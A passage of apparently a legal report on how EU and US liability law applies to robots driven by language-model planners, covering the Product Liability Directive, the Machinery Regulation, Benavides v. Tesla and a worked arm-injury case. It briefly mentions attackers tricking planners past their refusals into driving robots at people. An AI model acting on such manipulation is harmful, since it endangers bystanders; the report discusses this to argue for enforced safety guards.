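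No contract can limit a firm's liability to an injured person. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical uses of its robot models therefore could not remove an injured worker's claim. The ban might still help the company, because a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design. That would be easier to prove if an integrator had ignored the ban and built no guard.

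The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, lost private data and damage to property, but not property that people use only for work. If the inspection drone hit a firefighting aircraft, an injured crew member could claim, but the aircraft's owner could not claim for damage to the wing. The Directive also does not cover a breach of privacy alone, so someone the drone filmed through a window would have to rely on other laws.

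### Defects, updates and attacks

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, including predictable misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. The Directive's introductory text, which guides courts in interpreting it, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An integrator would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted the planner's command.

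Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a robot needs a speed limit, a warning in the manual that the planner is unreliable does not replace it. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an integrator does not have to match the best guard on the market.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a connected service within their control, or if they failed to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, itself or through another firm.

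If the provider of the inspection drone's planner replaces the model without notice and the new version flies the drone into a worker, the provider may be mainly at fault under the argument from control. Under the Directive, the worker can still claim the full amount from the integrator, who authorised the connection to the provider's server. This is harsh on the integrator, but the worker does not have to find out which firm changed what. The integrator can then seek a contribution from the provider.

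A security weakness can also make a product defective, and the attacker's role in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If someone tricks a planner into driving a robot at a bystander, the court would ask how much resistance to such tricks the public is entitled to expect. Published tests in which attackers succeeded most of the time would make it hard to defend a robot that relied on refusal alone. A product that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection may be defective too, so the integrator needs a tested fallback action for when the planner stops responding.

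Manufacturers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so an integrator could not use the defence just because it had not read the research. Member states may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws.

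### What an injured person has to prove

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For a robot with a language model, this could require records that only the companies hold and expertise that few people have. The Directive therefore lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. It also requires courts to presume a defect in these situations:

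- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The introductory text gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and adds that the claimant need not explain how the system's features create the difficulty.

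Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. An integrator could do so with the kind of log described earlier. If the law required the product to keep such records and the product could not, the court would presume a defect.

### The countries that have adopted the Directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, and a private person generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. All 27 member states must write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and another twelve states had drafts. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

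The German law goes further on evidence by letting courts also order disclosure from firms that are not defendants, such as suppliers and software providers. A worker who sues only the integrator could ask the court to order the model provider to produce its records. Such a firm may withhold records to protect its trade secrets, and its refusal does not lead the court to presume a defect.

The new rules cover products that firms place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law, says "after 9 December", but a later correction made the start a day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. If an integrator adds a language model to a ten-year-old robot arm, and this changes the arm's purpose and creates new hazards, the law treats the result as a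 new product and the integrator as its manufacturer.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for new machines from 20 January 2027. Unlike a directive, it does not need national laws to take effect. It covers industrial robots, but it excludes means of transport by air and aviation products whose safety is already covered by aviation law. The inspection drone would therefore mostly fall under aviation rules, although a robot arm mounted on a drone might not.

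The requirement most relevant to planners, in Annex III, section 1.2.1, concerns machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and the manufacturer must be able to correct the machine at all times.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". If a planner's parameters stay fixed after delivery, its maker could argue that it is not self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. An integrator should not rely on the narrow reading, and would gain little from it, because the same section sets requirements for all control systems. A logic error must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the system must withstand foreseeable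 malicious attempts to cause one. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.

Model refusal alone almost certainly could not keep a machine within its movement space as the Regulation requires. The Regulation does not prescribe a technology, but it requires that errors in this kind of system not create a hazard, and a refusal is itself an output of such a system. In the RoboGuard tests, attackers usually got past the planner's refusals. The Regulation allows for requirements that current technology may not fully meet, but this exception does not help with movement space, because a controller can already enforce a boundary.

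The meaning of "defined task" is less clear. If the task is to move boxes between two shelves, the integrator can give the planner only the tools for that job. If the task is to help in a kitchen, restricting the tools can't ensure that every pour is part of the task, and the integrator may have to rely partly on the model's judgement. The integrator would still have to define the task, and a narrow definition would be easier to enforce. No court has tested these readings yet, since the requirement does not apply before January 2027.

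The Regulation also makes it harder to use a learning model for a safety function than to use ordinary code. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Manufacturers of ordinary logic units that perform safety functions can assess their own products if they follow recognised standards in full.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Records of new versions of safety software must be available for five years. These records are meant to let the authorities check that the machine complies. But if a machine cannot keep them, an injured person can use that failure to establish a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive.

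A worker who proves that a robot broke the movement-space rule, and was injured as a result, therefore does not also have to prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The new liability rules take effect shortly before the new machinery rules, so a robot arm sold on 15 December 2026 falls under the new liability rules but has to meet only the 2006 machinery rules.

### AI in machinery after the 2026 amendments

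The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The original Act applied these duties directly to AI that served as a safety component of a machine, so a manufacturer could have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

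The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on areas such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can follow the AI Act's standards, and authorities will presume that its AI meets the corresponding requirements.

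Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that strict requirements for AI that protects workers are necessary and should not be called an administrative burden. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so moving machinery out of the Act does not by itself create a longer wait. The content of the rules is less certain than their timing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, including the one on movement space, apply in full from January 2027.

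The Omnibus treats drones similarly. It amended the EU's aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components in aviation.

### Claims in the United States

American law has no single equivalent of the Directive. State courts developed most of the rules, which differ in detail from state to state, and an injured person often brings several kinds of claim at once.

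| Claim | Main question | What it asks about a missing guard |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Was the design unreasonably dangerous? | Would a practical guard have reduced the risk at acceptable cost? |
| Failure to warn | Did the maker give adequate warnings about foreseeable dangers? | Did the buyer know that only the model enforced the limit? |
| Negligence | Did the firm act with reasonable care? | Did the firm know, or should it have known, that the model could break the limit? |

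In many states, a person who claims a *design defect* has to identify a reasonable alternative design. The court then weighs the risk the alternative would have removed against its cost and any loss of usefulness. A height check in the inspection drone's tool is an easy alternative to propose, because it takes a few lines of code and blocks no flight the integrator wants. For the robot that poured boiling water on a child's hand, the claimant would have to propose a sensor or a valve that still let the robot make tea. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and some use both tests.

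A *failure to warn* claim concerns the information that came with the product. An integrator would have a weak defense if it sold an arm with a "maximum speed" setting and did not disclose that the setting was only a sentence in the planner's prompt. Even disclosure might not be enough, because courts often hold that a warning does not excuse a maker who could reasonably have removed the danger through a better design.

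*Negligence* concerns the firm's conduct, so internal messages, test results, earlier incidents and published studies of failed refusals matter more here. A negligence claim can also be brought against a company that supplies only a service. This helps a claimant suing a model provider, because American courts have not settled whether software on its own is a product. That question is less of an obstacle to a claim against the integrator or the machine maker, because a robot is certainly a product.

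### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver aid, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami.

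The claimants claimed that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways and other controlled-access roads, yet allowed drivers to use it elsewhere. In this report's terms, the car lacked a geofence, which could have compared its position with a map of suitable roads and prevented Autopilot from working on that road. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, US transport accident investigators had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The claimants also argued that Tesla's marketing had led drivers to trust the system too much.

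Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. He had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator, and he admitted that he had not been watching the road. Tesla also argued that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. This was its best point, because a geofence would have prevented the harm only if McGee would have driven more attentively without Autopilot, and he might have reached for the phone anyway.

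On 1 August 2025, the jury found that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and did not divide them between Tesla and McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million in total and said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so Tesla's remaining option was the federal appeals court.

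Prosecutors in the Uber case charged only the backup driver, but this jury could divide the responsibility. It put most of the fault on the inattentive driver and still held the company liable for leaving out a limit. The verdict binds only the parties, and another jury could weigh McGee's foot on the accelerator differently. But it shows integrators that a company can face an expensive verdict when a machine's instructions state where it should operate and nothing in the machine enforces that limit.

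### A delivery robot and a federal proposal

Starship Technologies, which makes small wheeled robots that deliver food along pavements, faces a claim in Arizona over one of them. The trial is likely to begin in early 2027 and, if it goes ahead, may give an early indication of how a jury judges a robot with no driver inside.

Arizona has rules on insurance and human oversight for such robots. Insurance makes an injured person more likely to receive the money a court awards, but it does not settle whether the robot was defective. An oversight rule can matter more, because breaking it may be evidence of negligence. Obeying it usually helps a defendant, but a jury can still find negligence if one person was watching too many robots or had no quick way to stop them.

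A Senate proposal from 2026 would set federal liability rules for the makers and users of advanced AI models. Unless Congress passes it, state law will continue to govern most of these liability claims. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design or failure to warn. A business that uses a system would be liable in the developer's place if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

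Rules that divide responsibility between makers and users are hard to apply to an integrator, who uses the model and makes the robot. If the law treats the integrator only as a user, the model's maker may have less reason to announce changes to the model. If the law holds the model's maker responsible for everything, the integrator has less reason to build a guard, although it is usually in the best position to build one.

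### One accident under both systems

Suppose a factory buys a robot arm that moves parts between benches. The integrator put "move slowly when someone is near" in the planner's prompt instead of using the arm's safety-rated speed limit. In March 2027, the planner commands the arm to move at its full speed of 2 metres a second as a worker reaches across a bench. With the masses and stiffness used earlier, the arm hits her hand with a peak force of about 410 newtons, eight times the force at 0.25 metres a second.

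In Germany, the worker would normally receive benefits from the statutory accident insurance first. She could then sue the integrator under the new product liability law, and the insurer could sue for any part of her claim that it has taken over. The integrator is the manufacturer of the combined product, even though it made neither the arm nor the model.

Her lawyer would start with the Machinery Regulation. An error in the arm's control logic led to a hazardous situation, and the integrator had not provided an available protective measure. If she proves this breach, the court presumes that the product was defective, so she does not have to explain why the planner ignored its prompt. A crushed hand is typical of an arm that moves too fast near people, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

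The product would lack the safety that the law requires even if the planner had obeyed the prompt in every test, and the integrator could not use the unexpected command as a defence. If the provider had updated the model in February, the integrator would remain liable for the update because it had authorised the connection. The court could reduce or refuse the worker's compensation if she had deliberately climbed over a barrier, but reaching across a bench is foreseeable.

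She could also sue the model provider as the maker of a component. The provider would reply that the defect lay in the design of the finished product, which had no speed limit outside the model. This defence looks strong if the provider stated in its documents that the model was unsuitable for safety functions, and weaker if it promoted the model for controlling robot arms near people. The arm's maker is in the best position, because it supplied a safety-rated limit that the integrator did not enable.

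In the United States, workers' compensation would pay the worker's medical costs and part of her wages, and would usually prevent her from suing her employer. She could sue the integrator for a design defect and propose the obvious alternative of switching on the speed limit that the arm already had. If setting and testing the limit would have taken an engineer two days, the integrator could hardly claim that it cost too much. If the integrator had told the factory that the arm slowed down near people, she would also have a claim for failure to warn. To support a negligence claim, she could cite published tests in which most models failed to work out the correct reduced speed.

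How much each defendant pays could depend on where she sues. Suppose the jury puts her losses at $1 million and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the integrator, 25 per cent to her employer and 15 per cent to the model provider. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the integrator would pay $600,000 and the provider $150,000, and she could not sue her employer for the remaining $250,000. In other states, the integrator might have to pay more than its share. Under the Directive, the integrator would owe her full compensation even if her employer had contributed to the accident. However, an American jury could add punitive damages if it found the integrator had knowingly taken a serious risk.

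The integrator would have a better case if it had used the speed limit and the guard's camera had failed to detect her hand. In Germany, she could no longer point to a missing protective measure. She could argue that the camera was not reliable enough for a safety function, or that she was entitled to the easier standard of proof because the defect was difficult to prove. In the United States, she would have to propose a better sensor, and the integrator could respond by citing that sensor's cost and false blocks, along with its own test results.
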